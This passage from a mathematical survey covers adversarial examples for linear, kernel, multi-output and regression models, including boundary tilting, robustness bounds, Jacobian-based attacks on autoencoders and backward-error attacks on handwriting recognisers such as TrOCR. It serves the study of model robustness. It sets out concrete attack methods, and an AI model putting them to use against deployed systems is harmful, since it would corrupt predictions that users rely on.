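These calculations concern only the change in the score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score itself may grow just as fast. If new pixels resemble the old ones and receive similar weights, w·x also grows in proportion to d, and the infinity-norm distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁ stays the same. They tested this by enlarging images of threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear SVM on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate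 of 2.7%. The perturbation that caused 99% of the images to be misclassified had a length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in each case.

This result shows that high dimension alone does not bring the boundary close. However, enlarging an image adds pixels but little information, so the contributions of neighbouring pixels rise and fall together. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers the opposite case, a weight vector with a random direction. If the features are also independent with mean zero, the typical score grows only like √d while ‖w‖₁ grows like d, so the distance shrinks like 1/√d. The disagreement is therefore about how the score of real data grows as features are added, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

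Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. In every image, the left half consists of random pixels and the right half is either all black or all white. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class assigned weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then also be unsure of the class.

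### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the boundary may lie close to the data because it is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the two classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 100) both classify every point correctly, since the second feature is always zero. But each point is at distance 1 from the first model's boundary and only about 0.01 from the second's, which an attacker can cross by slightly changing the second feature.

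They measure the tilt by the angle between w and the line joining the class means. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class mean has zero tilt. A large tilt may reduce accuracy only slightly. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

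For an SVM separating threes from sevens, the tilt depended on regularisation, the penalty that keeps the SVM's weights small. With a strong penalty, the tilt was about 4 degrees and the perturbations looked like the difference between an average three and an average seven. Weakening the penalty raised the tilt to about 83 degrees and made the perturbations look like random noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty, so the largest tilts came with overfitting and did not improve accuracy.

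The penalty helped only when it applied directly to the pixels. In another test, Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data so that every direction had the same variance, which greatly magnified the directions that had almost no variance before. The SVM then had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the label it assigned. Such a model is also sensitive to random noise. They suspected that a nonlinear form of tilting affects deep networks, but their experiments covered only linear models.

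### Limits set by the data

Training cannot place a boundary far from both classes if the classes are close together. Fawzi and colleagues used this to derive an upper bound on the average 2-norm distance ρ from an input to the boundary. Assume that the classes are equally common, that b = 0 and that no input has a 2-norm greater than M. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the class means.

If the classifier makes no errors, the distance is w·x/‖w‖₂ for the positive class and −w·x/‖w‖₂ for the negative class. Averaging over both gives

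ρ = w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (2‖w‖₂) = ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ cos δ,

where δ is the tilt angle of Tanay and Griffin. The cosine is at most 1, so the average distance cannot exceed half the distance between the means. An error makes the sum count a distance as negative, and correcting this adds at most 2M. For an error rate r, the bound becomes

ρ ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 2Mr.

With unequal classes or a nonzero b, it is ‖p₊μ₊ − p₋μ₋‖₂ + M(|p₊ − p₋| + 4r), where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the two classes. This version assumes that |b| ≤ M‖w‖₂, since a larger |b| would give every input the same label.

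In the example with vertical and horizontal lines, the class means differ only in background brightness and lie 0.2 apart. An error-free linear classifier can therefore have an average distance of at most 0.1, and the classifier that sums the pixels reaches this bound. The bound is much less informative when the classifier makes errors. The linear SVM for fours and fives misclassified 7% of images of length one, so the error term alone contributes 0.14 to the bound, well above the measured average distance of 0.08.

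Fawzi and colleagues also studied quadratic classifiers, f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues. They assume that neither the largest nor the smallest eigenvalue is more than K times the other in absolute value. The relevant difference between the classes is now in their second moments, the average products of pairs of features, which form the matrices C₊ and C₋:

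ρ ≤ 2√(K(‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖_* + 2M²r)).

The norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The paper has M instead of M², which is valid only if M is at most one. Two classes with nearly equal means can have very different second moments, so a quadratic classifier may be robust even when no accurate linear classifier is.

For two-by-two-pixel images of lines, a quadratic classifier can compare the squared contrast between the columns with the squared contrast between the rows. It makes no errors, and its distance to the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the background brightness. If the background differs from zero by 0.05, the distance for the best linear classifier is only 0.1. The upper bound for quadratic classifiers is 2.19 here, about three times the true distance. A high upper bound allows for a robust classifier but does not guarantee that training will find one.

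The √d gap between noise and attack holds for every linear classifier and needs no assumption about the data. Suppose x lies at distance ρ from the boundary and the noise has length s. The noise changes the label only if its component along w is at least ρ, and for a random direction the probability of this is at most 2 exp(−dρ²/(2s²)). Setting this equal to a tolerated probability P and solving for s gives

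s = ρ√d / √(2 ln(2/P)),

which is the lower bound that Fawzi and colleagues prove for P below 1/12. The tolerated probability enters only through a logarithm, so tightening it from 1% to one in a million shortens the guaranteed noise length by only about 40%.

### Perturbations that keep the true label

A label change counts as a model error only if the true label stays the same. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study this for data whose true labels also come from a linear rule, with weight vector w*. They call an attack consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged, which requires η·w* = 0. With an intercept added to their condition, such an attack exists exactly when

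ε · min_ν ‖w − νw*‖_q ≥ |w·x + b|.

Minimizing over all numbers ν removes the part of w that lies along the true weights w*. For the 2-norm, the minimum equals ‖w‖₂ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and w*.

Suppose the true weights in the three-feature example are w* = (1, 0, 1), with no intercept. Subtracting 2w* from w leaves (0, −1, 0), so the smallest consistent perturbation is (0, 3, 0), which is three times as long as the unrestricted one.

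The condition is stricter than requiring the true label to stay the same. The earlier perturbation (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3) makes the model misclassify x but keeps the true label, because the true score falls from 2 to 2/3 and stays positive. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives a simple sufficient condition that covers this case: x lies further from the true boundary than from the model's. Here the distances are 1.41 and 1.

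For Gaussian inputs with independent features of variance 1/d, the probability that a consistent 2-norm attack exists is 2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function. With ε = 0.1 and an angle θ of 30 degrees, this probability is 38% for 100 features and nearly 100% for 10,000. The growth depends on the inputs forming a single cloud centred on the boundary. Classes with a wide gap between them, like the black and white half-images, behave differently.

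### More features than training points

When a linear regression has more features than training points, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, including any noise in the labels. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖₂. Such a model can still predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Its robustness depends on the size of its weights.

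Ribeiro and Schön first consider d independent features of variance one, n training points, a true weight vector of length s and label noise of variance σ². For large d and n with d > n, the fitted weights satisfy

‖w‖₂² ≈ s²n/d + σ²n/(d − n).

With s = σ = 1, this falls from 1.5 at twice as many features as training points to 0.21 at ten times as many. Extra features therefore make the model more robust to 2-norm attacks. Infinity-norm attacks depend on ‖w‖₁, which is roughly √d times ‖w‖₂, so it does not shrink. Ribeiro and Schön derive this last rate from a conjecture about random projections that agrees with their simulations.

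A model can even become more accurate and more fragile at once. In their example, each of d features equals y/√d plus independent noise of variance 1/d, and y has variance one. A model with all weights equal to 1/√d has a mean squared error of 1/d, but its ‖w‖₁ is √d. With 10,000 features, the error without an attack is 0.0001, but an attack with an infinity-norm budget of 0.01 can raise it to more than 1, which is worse than predicting zero every time.

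The budget in this example is larger than it looks, because a typical feature has a size of only 0.014. The features shrink as d grows, which keeps the input's length constant, but the budget per feature stays the same. Ribeiro and Schön point out that well-known arguments, including the one by Goodfellow and colleagues, contain the same mismatch. They tested its effect on data generated from 20 hidden variables, with 200 training points. The infinity-norm risk grew linearly with the number of features when they scaled the features to keep the input's 2-norm constant, but hardly changed when they kept the largest entry roughly constant instead.

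Even 2-norm attacks can cause very large errors when feature variances are unequal. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study a setting in which the minimum-norm solution's ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows. Unless the label noise is very small, the solution's adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed perturbation budget, even though the true function is robust.

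The cause is how the model fits noise. Suppose one training label is wrong by 1, and the model fits this error using 10,000 weak features of typical size 0.001. In that training input, these features form a vector of length 0.1, so their weight vector needs a length of 10. In a new input, the weak features point in an unrelated direction and change the prediction by only about 0.01. An attacker who moves them by 0.1 along the weight vector changes the prediction by 1. This is boundary tilting in a regression model, with large weights in directions where ordinary data hardly vary. Without label noise, the fitted weight vector is a projection of the true one, so it cannot be longer.

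Hao and Zhang also prove that, under further conditions, no strength of the ridge penalty ‖w‖₂² makes both the ordinary and the adversarial risk small. Training on perturbed inputs may also fail to help if the perturbation budget is too small. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that, up to a threshold budget, the exact fit to the training data with the smallest dual norm already minimizes the adversarial training loss.

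Later work has found no simple rule for how the number of features affects robustness. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the adversarial risk of every estimator that fits its training data exactly. It also describes earlier results showing that adversarially trained linear models have the lowest risk with more features than training points when there is no attack, but not once attacks are strong enough. For classification, Vilucchio and colleagues find that extra parameters can improve overall robustness while making some inputs more vulnerable to label-preserving attacks, and that these trends can reverse when the number of parameters is extremely large.

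## Models with many outputs: Jacobians and operator norms

Many models return a vector of numbers instead of a label. An image autoencoder returns a value for every pixel, and a linear regression can predict several quantities at once. As in regression with one output, the attacker tries to change the output as much as the limit on the perturbation allows, because there is no decision boundary to cross. In the earlier of their 2018 papers, Balda and colleagues choose the perturbation η to maximise ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖₂ subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

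A large change in a classifier's scores may leave the margin between classes unchanged. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and raising one input by 1 adds 5 to both scores, while raising another input by 1 adds 1 to the second class's score only. Only the second input changes the margin, even though the first changes the output vector far more.

With several outputs, the first-order approximation is f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + Jη, where J is the Jacobian at x, with one row per output and one column per input. The largest ‖Jη‖₂ subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε is ε times the operator norm of J, written ‖J‖_{p→2}. How hard this norm is to compute depends on p.

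### The worst perturbation in three norms

Consider a model with two inputs, two outputs and the Jacobian J = [[3, 1], [0, 2]], so the first output rises by 3 per unit of the first input and by 1 per unit of the second. Let ε = 1.

For the 2-norm, write ‖Jη‖₂² as ηᵀJᵀJη. The matrix JᵀJ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ …. These are the right singular vectors and squared singular values of J. If η has the component cᵢ along vᵢ, then

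‖Jη‖₂² = Σᵢ σᵢ²cᵢ² ≤ σ₁² Σᵢ cᵢ² = σ₁²‖η‖₂².

The attacker reaches this bound with a perturbation of size ε along the top right singular vector, η = ±εv₁. In the example, JᵀJ = [[9, 3], [3, 5]] has eigenvalues 7 ± √13, so σ₁ ≈ 3.26. The best perturbation is about (0.88, 0.47), and it changes the output by 3.26. Its negative works equally well in the linear approximation, but the two can have different effects on a nonlinear model, so an attacker should try both.

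A random direction of length ε gives a mean squared output change of ε²(σ₁² + … + σ_d²)/d, where d is the number of inputs and any missing singular values count as zero. The difference in effect between random noise and an attack is therefore largest when a few singular values dominate. *JIVE* (2026) found this pattern in two distilled image generators, which are trained to produce an image in very few steps. Their singular values fell off rapidly, and random perturbations hardly altered the final image. But v₁ is the best direction only for small perturbations. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applies the method to models that predict brain responses to images, and warns that curvature can change both the best direction and its effect at larger budgets.

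For the 1-norm constraint ‖η‖₁ ≤ ε, let Jᵢ be the i-th column of J. The output change is Σᵢ ηᵢJᵢ, and its length is at most Σᵢ |ηᵢ|‖Jᵢ‖₂, which is at most ε times the length of the longest column. The attacker reaches this bound by putting the whole budget into the input whose column is longest. The columns in the example have lengths 3 and √5 ≈ 2.24, so η = (1, 0) changes the output by 3.

Column lengths also help explain attacks on physics models. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies networks that predict whole fields of values in nuclear cooling systems. It finds that a network's vulnerability to sparse attacks depends on how the column lengths are distributed across inputs, not on their total. If a few inputs account for most of the sensitivity, changing them is enough to disrupt the prediction.

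The infinity-norm is the difficult case. The function ‖Jη‖₂ is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, where every entry is +ε or −ε. In the example, (1, 1) gives the output change (4, 2), of length 4.47, while (1, −1) gives a change of length 2.83. With d inputs there are 2^d corners, and finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in d. With a single output, each entry of η could take the sign of its weight, but with several, a sign that increases the change in one output may reduce the change in another.

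Balda and colleagues point out the link to MaxCut, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight. Here the vertices are the inputs, and the two groups contain those with plus and minus signs. Expanding the square gives

‖Jη‖₂² = ε²(‖Σᵢ Jᵢ‖₂² − 4 Σ Jᵢ·Jⱼ),

where the last sum runs over pairs of inputs with opposite signs. The edge between i and j thus has the weight −Jᵢ·Jⱼ, and a good attack separates inputs whose columns point in opposing directions. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, gives approximate solutions. Balda and colleagues put its cost at about d⁶ operations, too many for images.

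They use a greedy rule instead. It sorts the inputs by column length and gives the longest column a plus sign. Each later column gets the sign that makes its inner product with the sum so far positive. The rule always finds the best corner with two inputs, as in the example, but it can fail with three. For J = [[5, 0, 2], [1, 3, −2]], it gives three plus signs, which change the output by 7.28, whereas (1, −1, 1) changes it by 8.06.

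Balda and colleagues give no optimality guarantee for the rule, but a weak one follows from the fact that each step adds at least ‖Jᵢ‖₂² to the squared length of the sum. The final output change is therefore at least ε√(Σᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖₂²), which equals the root-mean-square output change from choosing the signs at random (6.56 in the three-input example).

The choice of output norm also matters. Balda Cañizares's thesis lists which norm combinations have simple solutions, and the table applies that list to the two-input example.

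| Budget on η | Sum of output changes (1-norm) | Length of output change (2-norm) | Largest single output change (infinity-norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 3, largest column | 3, largest column | 3, largest entry |
| 2-norm | 4.24, NP-hard in general | 3.26, top singular value | 3.16, longest row |
| infinity-norm | 6, NP-hard in general | 4.47, NP-hard in general | 4, largest row sum of absolute values |

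An analyst who needs only the largest change in any single output can avoid the hard cases by treating each row as a linear model with one output, calculating ε times the row's dual norm and taking the largest result.

### Linear regression and principal components

For a linear regression with several outputs, f(x) = Wx + b, the Jacobian is W everywhere. A perturbation η changes the output by exactly Wη, so the formulas for the 1-norm and 2-norm give the true worst case at any budget. Under the infinity-norm, the calculation for each corner is also exact, but the best corner is still hard to find.

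Principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping only the directions in which they vary most, is another linear map. It subtracts the mean from x and multiplies the result by a matrix with perpendicular rows of length one, so all nonzero singular values equal 1. A perturbation of length ε can change the compressed output by at most ε, and any perturbation of that length within the retained subspace changes it by exactly ε.

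If the analyst also divides each component by its standard deviation, a common step called whitening, the singular values become the reciprocals of the standard deviations. The worst perturbation then lies along the retained component with the least variance. If that component has a standard deviation of 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.1 in that direction changes the output by 10. This matches the extreme sensitivity that Tanay and Griffin found after rescaling their digit images.

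The singular-vector attack also works on estimators that are neither linear nor neural networks. *Characterization of the Basin of Convexity for Multi-Snapshot Spike Deconvolution* (2026) studies a classical method for recovering the positions of sharp spikes from noisy measurements. The paper uses the implicit function theorem to derive the Jacobian of the estimated positions with respect to the noise, then puts all the noise along the Jacobian's top right singular vector to test how tight its theoretical error bound is. The attack therefore needs only a differentiable relation between input and output, though for a nonlinear estimator it is a first-order approximation.

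### When the true output is unknown

To make a prediction as wrong as possible, and not merely different, the attacker needs the true output y. Let e = f(x) − y be the error before the attack. In the first-order approximation, the squared error afterwards is

‖e + Jη‖₂² = ‖e‖₂² + 2e·Jη + ‖Jη‖₂².

For a fixed perturbation size, the middle term is largest along the gradient direction Jᵀe, and the last term is largest along v₁. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) shows that the two directions nearly coincide only if the existing error lies mainly along the output direction that v₁ produces. In the two-input example, suppose e = (0, 1), so the gradient points along the second input. With a 2-norm budget of 0.1, the gradient direction raises the error from 1 to 1.20, and v₁ raises it to 1.14. With a budget of 1, the gradient direction raises it to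 3.16, and v₁ raises it to 3.67.

Balda and colleagues describe maximising the full expression as NP-hard in general, but the problem is manageable under two of the three common norms. Under the 1-norm, the maximum lies at one of 2d corners, so the attacker can check them all. Under the 2-norm, the problem is the trust-region subproblem of numerical optimisation, which has efficient algorithms.

The attacker often does not know y. For an autoencoder, y is the input x itself, but for a model that colours grey photographs, the attacker cannot determine the true colours from the input. Balda and colleagues therefore assume that the model's prediction is correct, which makes both e and the gradient of the squared error zero at x. Because a gradient-based method then has no initial direction, they propose either maximising the quadratic term ‖Jη‖₂² directly or computing the gradient at x + η̃,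 where η̃ is a small random perturbation.

Near x, the gradient at the perturbed point is approximately 2JᵀJη̃. Repeatedly computing this gradient and rescaling it therefore approximates the power method, a standard way of finding the top singular vector of J by repeatedly multiplying a vector by JᵀJ and rescaling it. Starting from η = (0, 1) in the two-input example, the output change rises from 2.24 to 2.95 after one multiplication and 3.22 after two, close to the maximum of 3.26.

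The power method also saves memory. Balda and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder for colour images of 680 by 480 pixels, whose Jacobian would have almost a trillion entries. But the method only needs the products Jη and Jᵀu for given vectors η and u, which software can compute without storing J. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) had already described a version for general norms. For an infinity-norm budget and 2-norm output, its update amounts to

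η ← ε sign(JᵀJη).

This update can stop at a suboptimal corner. In the three-input example, it leaves the greedy solution unchanged, so the attacker needs several starting points. *Art of singular vectors* applies the method to a hidden layer of an image classifier and sums the effect over many images to find one perturbation that works on most of them. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on the number of changed pixels.

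### Attacks on one group of inputs

The 1-norm attack changes a single pixel in a grey image, but a colour pixel consists of three inputs, so changing one means changing a group of three. Balda and colleagues divide the inputs into groups and let the attacker change one group, by at most ε per entry. They call this a single-subset attack.

For the quadratic problem, they apply the greedy sign rule within each group and choose the group with the largest output change. Small groups don't need the greedy rule. A colour pixel has only four sign patterns up to an overall change of sign, so trying all four gives the exact answer. The search over groups takes longer because an image has as many groups as pixels.

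The linear version has a closed-form solution. If g is the gradient of the loss, the attacker chooses the group with the largest sum of |gⱼ| and moves each entry j in that group by ε in the direction of the sign of gⱼ. The same formula works against a classifier if g is the gradient of the negative margin. To change several groups, the attacker repeats this step, excluding the groups already changed.

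### The regression experiments of 2018

Balda and colleagues tested these attacks on their colourisation network and their two autoencoders, one for MNIST with 96% compression and one for CIFAR-10 with 50%. They measured damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. A drop of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold increase in mean squared error. In each test, they averaged the results over 20 randomly chosen images and compared the attack with random noise under the same type of limit.

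In the example shown, the MNIST autoencoder removed random noise but not a perturbation from the quadratic infinity-norm attack. This one-step attack was competitive with linear attacks that recompute the gradient several times. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood changes to a single pixel, but an attack on 100 pixels, just under a tenth of the image, damaged its output considerably more than random changes to the same number of pixels.

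The colourisation network was much more fragile. Iterating the linear attack lowered its output PSNR by more than 10 dB, although the perturbed grey images looked nearly identical to the originals. Balda and colleagues had no iterative version of the quadratic attack, because after the first step f(x + η) differs from the assumed true output and the linear term is no longer zero. Balda Cañizares later reported that the attacks also severely degraded the performance of a network that locates objects in photographs.

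The experiments show that regression networks can be vulnerable, but 20 images and one network per task are too few to say how vulnerability varies between types of model.

### Condition numbers and backward error

In the same month, Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, attributed attacks on regression networks to numerical instability and proposed a training penalty against it. Numerical analysts have two standard measures for such problems. The relative condition number is the largest ratio of the percentage change in the output to the percentage change in the input. The backward error is the size of the smallest input change that would make a given output exactly right. James Wilkinson developed backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s to study rounding errors, and Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2024) use it to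 study rounding errors in neural networks in *Deterministic and probabilistic backward error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*.

An attacker can replace the computed output with a desired one. *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* (2021) introduced this idea, and Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, developed it further. For a classifier, the desired output ŷ is any score vector in which the target class comes first. After linearisation, the smallest perturbation that produces ŷ in the 2-norm is

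η = J⁺(ŷ − f(x)),

where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J. A solver then chooses the ŷ that makes η shortest. This extends the minimum-norm program to several constraints, since the target class has to beat every other class and not only the current one. The 2021 work calls its attacks optimal, which is true of the linearised problem but not necessarily of the network itself.

Beerens and Higham also wanted perturbations that look natural in ink on paper. Ordinary attacks on handwritten digits leave smudges on the background. They therefore used a componentwise limit, |ηᵢ| ≤ ε|xᵢ|, which lets each pixel change only in proportion to its own value, so a background pixel of value zero cannot change. Minimising the largest proportional change turned large areas of ink grey, which was easy to see. Minimising the 2-norm of η under the same restriction produced digits that could have come from a blotchy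 pen.

The main test used a small MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 97% accuracy. The iterative attacks recomputed the Jacobian 30 times and applied a tenth of the proposed correction at each step. Without the ink restriction, they needed slightly smaller perturbations in the 2-norm than DeepFool and PGD. One likely reason is that each step minimises the whole perturbation so far, while DeepFool minimises only the next step.

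The restriction changed which errors were easiest to cause. For nines, the smallest perturbation in the unrestricted attack was towards a seven in 42% of cases and towards a four in 23%. In the ink attack, it was towards a four in 63% of cases, because removing ink from the top of a nine leaves an open four. The attacks worked just as well when Beerens and Higham estimated the Jacobian from the network's scores by changing one pixel at a time, so an attacker needs access to the scores but not to the network's internals.

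Beerens and Higham also tested whether condition numbers predict which images are vulnerable. For the 2-norm and for componentwise changes, these are

μ₂ = ‖J‖_{2→2}‖x‖₂/‖f(x)‖₂ and μ∞ = ‖|J||x|‖∞/‖f(x)‖∞,

where |J| and |x| contain absolute values. For the linear model f(x) = Jx with the two-input Jacobian and x = (1, −1), the output is (2, −2), so μ₂ is 1.63 and μ∞ is 2. Changing each input by 1% of its value can thus change the larger output by 2%, as the input (1.01, −0.99) confirms with a first output of 2.04.

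On 1,000 correctly classified digits, μ₂ correlated at −0.52 with the size of the smallest perturbation found. Attacks tended to be easier when the condition number was higher, but the relation was weak. For μ∞ the correlations were −0.33 and −0.34, depending on the version of the ink attack. Beerens and Higham suggest that ink attacks need larger perturbations, for which the linearisation is less accurate. A more basic limitation of the condition number as a test of classifiers is that it ignores the margin. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all labels unchanged but changes ‖f(x)‖ and therefore the condition number. This objection mostly does not apply to regression, where the size of the output is itself meaningful.

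Beerens and Higham later attacked TrOCR, which reads handwritten lines and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They used its smallest version, with 62 million parameters, and tried to replace one randomly chosen token with the system's tenth most likely choice. The backward-error attack succeeded on 8.4% of the images and FGSM on 8.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty for missing the target, succeeded on 25.7%, with larger perturbations that were still invisible.

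The backward-error attack therefore lost the advantage it had on the small network, at least in this form. To save computation, Beerens and Higham required the target token to outscore only the current token, not the whole vocabulary, and ran five iterations, while the Carlini–Wagner attack could take up to 50. Causing arbitrary errors was much easier. Invisible perturbations could turn the output into nonsense that needed more character corrections than there were characters in the original line.

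## Kernel models: input gradients, attacks and guarantees

A kernel model is nonlinear in its input but linear in feature space. Every kernel K has a feature map φ, a function that turns an input into a vector, possibly with infinitely many entries, so that K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Substituting this into f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b gives

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, with w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ).

The length of w is the RKHS norm, written ‖f‖. An analyst can calculate it without knowing φ, because ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ).

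Attackers can change φ(x) only by changing x. For example, a model with one input and the kernel (1 + xx′)² has φ(x) = (1, √2x, x²). As x varies, φ(x) moves along a curve in three-dimensional space and cannot reach almost all points off that curve. An attacker therefore needs the derivative of f with respect to x. If attackers could add any vector to φ(x), the formulas for linear classifiers would apply, and the distance to the boundary would be |f(x)|/‖f‖.

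### Gradients of common kernels

Training fixes the weights αᵢ, so the gradient of the model is a weighted sum of kernel gradients:

∇f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ∇K(x, xᵢ).

| Kernel | K(x, xᵢ) | Gradient with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·xᵢ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (x·xᵢ + c)^p | p(x·xᵢ + c)^(p−1) xᵢ |
| Gaussian | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²) | −2γ(x − xᵢ)K(x, xᵢ) |
| Laplacian | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₁) | −γ sign(x − xᵢ)K(x, xᵢ) |

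The polynomial and Gaussian rows follow from the chain rule. For the polynomial kernel, the gradient is the derivative of the power, p(x·xᵢ + c)^(p−1), times the gradient of the inner product, xᵢ. For the Gaussian, it is the kernel itself times the gradient of the exponent, −2γ(x − xᵢ).

With a Gaussian kernel, each training point contributes a vector to the gradient along the line between itself and x. The vector's length is zero at the training point, peaks at |αᵢ|√(2γ/e) at a distance of 1/√(2γ), and then decays toward zero, so the model's gradient vanishes far from the data. With a polynomial kernel, each training point contributes a multiple of xᵢ. For degrees above one, this multiple usually grows as x moves away from the origin, so the gradient tends to become very large far from the data.

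With one input feature, the Laplacian kernel exp(−γ|x − xᵢ|) has a kink at the training point xᵢ, where its slope changes from γ to −γ, so it has no derivative there. With several features, there is a kink wherever an entry of x equals the corresponding entry of a training point, which happens often in data such as word counts. At a kink, an attacker can use any slope between the two one-sided values, such as zero, but the first-order approximation fails across the kink.

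Computing a gradient takes one kernel evaluation for each training point with a nonzero weight. In an SVM, only points on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the decision boundary can have nonzero weights.

### Two training points on a line

A model with one input and two training points shows how well the gradient predicts the distance to the boundary. Let

f(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 2)²)

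with γ = 1, so the positive class has its training point at 0 and the negative class at 2. By symmetry, the boundary is at x = 1. The derivative is

f′(x) = −2x exp(−x²) + 2(x − 2) exp(−(x − 2)²).

At x = 0.5, the score is 0.673 and the slope is −1.095. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.673/1.095 ≈ 0.61, a little more than the true distance of 0.5. At x = 0, the score is 0.982 but the slope is only −0.073, so the estimate is 13.4 when the true distance is 1. The Gaussian centred at 0 is flat at its peak, so the whole slope comes from the Gaussian centred at the other training point, whose value at x = 0 is 0.018.

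The single step of 13.4 would move the input to where both Gaussians are practically zero. The score there is negative, but so small that adding a constant of 0.001 to f would make it positive again. Small steps work much better because the slope has the correct sign from 0 to 1, so ten steps of length 0.1 bring the input to the boundary.

From x = −0.5, even small steps fail to reach the boundary. The slope there is +0.769, so the score falls as x moves left, away from the boundary. The linear estimate places the boundary 1.01 to the left, but it is actually 1.5 to the right. As x keeps moving left, the score approaches zero but stays positive. The same happens from every starting point below about −0.03. This is a one-dimensional version of the misleading explanation that Baehrens and colleagues found at the outer edge of a class.

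### Golland's discriminative direction

Golland needed gradients of kernel classifiers for a medical problem. An SVM could distinguish the brain scans of schizophrenia patients from those of a control group by the shape of the hippocampus, but it did not show how the shapes differed. Golland therefore looked for a change that moves an example towards the other class and alters as little else as possible.

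Suppose x moves by a tiny step s, so its image in feature space moves by z = φ(x + s) − φ(x). The score depends only on the part of z that lies along w. Golland treated the remaining part, e, as irrelevant change and minimised its squared length,

‖e‖² = ‖z‖² − (z·w)²/‖w‖²,

over all steps s of a fixed length. For tiny steps, z·w equals s·∇f(x), and ‖z‖² equals sᵀHs. The matrix H contains the mixed derivatives ∂²K(u, v)/∂uⱼ∂vₖ at u = v = x, and describes how far the image moves for a step in each direction. Substituting both gives

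‖e‖² = sᵀ(H − ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ/‖f‖²)s.

The best s is the bracketed matrix's eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Its negative is equally good, so the analyst picks the sign that moves the example towards the other class.

For the linear kernel, H is the identity matrix, the solution is the gradient, and the irrelevant change is zero. For the Gaussian kernel, H is 2γ times the identity, so all steps of equal length move the image equally far. Minimising the irrelevant part then means maximising the part along w, and the solution is again the gradient. But some irrelevant change remains, because usually no input step moves the image exactly along w.

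For the polynomial kernel (1 + u·v)^p, the matrix is

H = p(1 + ‖x‖²)^(p−1) I + p(p − 1)(1 + ‖x‖²)^(p−2) xxᵀ.

The second term makes the image move further when x moves towards or away from the origin, so the solution generally differs from the gradient. For example, if p = 2, x = (1, 0), ∇f(x) = (1, 1) and ‖f‖ = 1, then H has 6 and 4 on its diagonal, and the bracketed matrix is [[5, −1], [−1, 3]]. Its smallest eigenvalue is 2.59, and the corresponding eigenvector, proportional to (1, 2.41), gives the discriminative direction. This direction is at 67.5 degrees to the first axis, compared with 45 degrees for the gradient.

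An attacker with a 2-norm budget should still follow the gradient here, because that direction changes the score most for a given step length and the attacker has no reason to avoid irrelevant changes in feature space. The interpretation tool and the attack therefore use the same direction for linear and Gaussian kernels, but usually not for polynomial ones.

Golland recommended studying the support vectors, because they lie near the boundary, and giving more importance to those with large gradients. In the two-point example, the slope is 20 times as steep at the boundary as at the training point. On artificial data, linear, quadratic and Gaussian classifiers agreed on the direction where there were enough examples to locate the boundary, but disagreed where the boundary's position depended mostly on the kernel. In the hippocampus study, the main change was in the bulbous head, and five support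 vectors from each group showed almost the same deformation. The direction describes the fitted classifier, so it is evidence about the disease only if the classifier has found a real difference.

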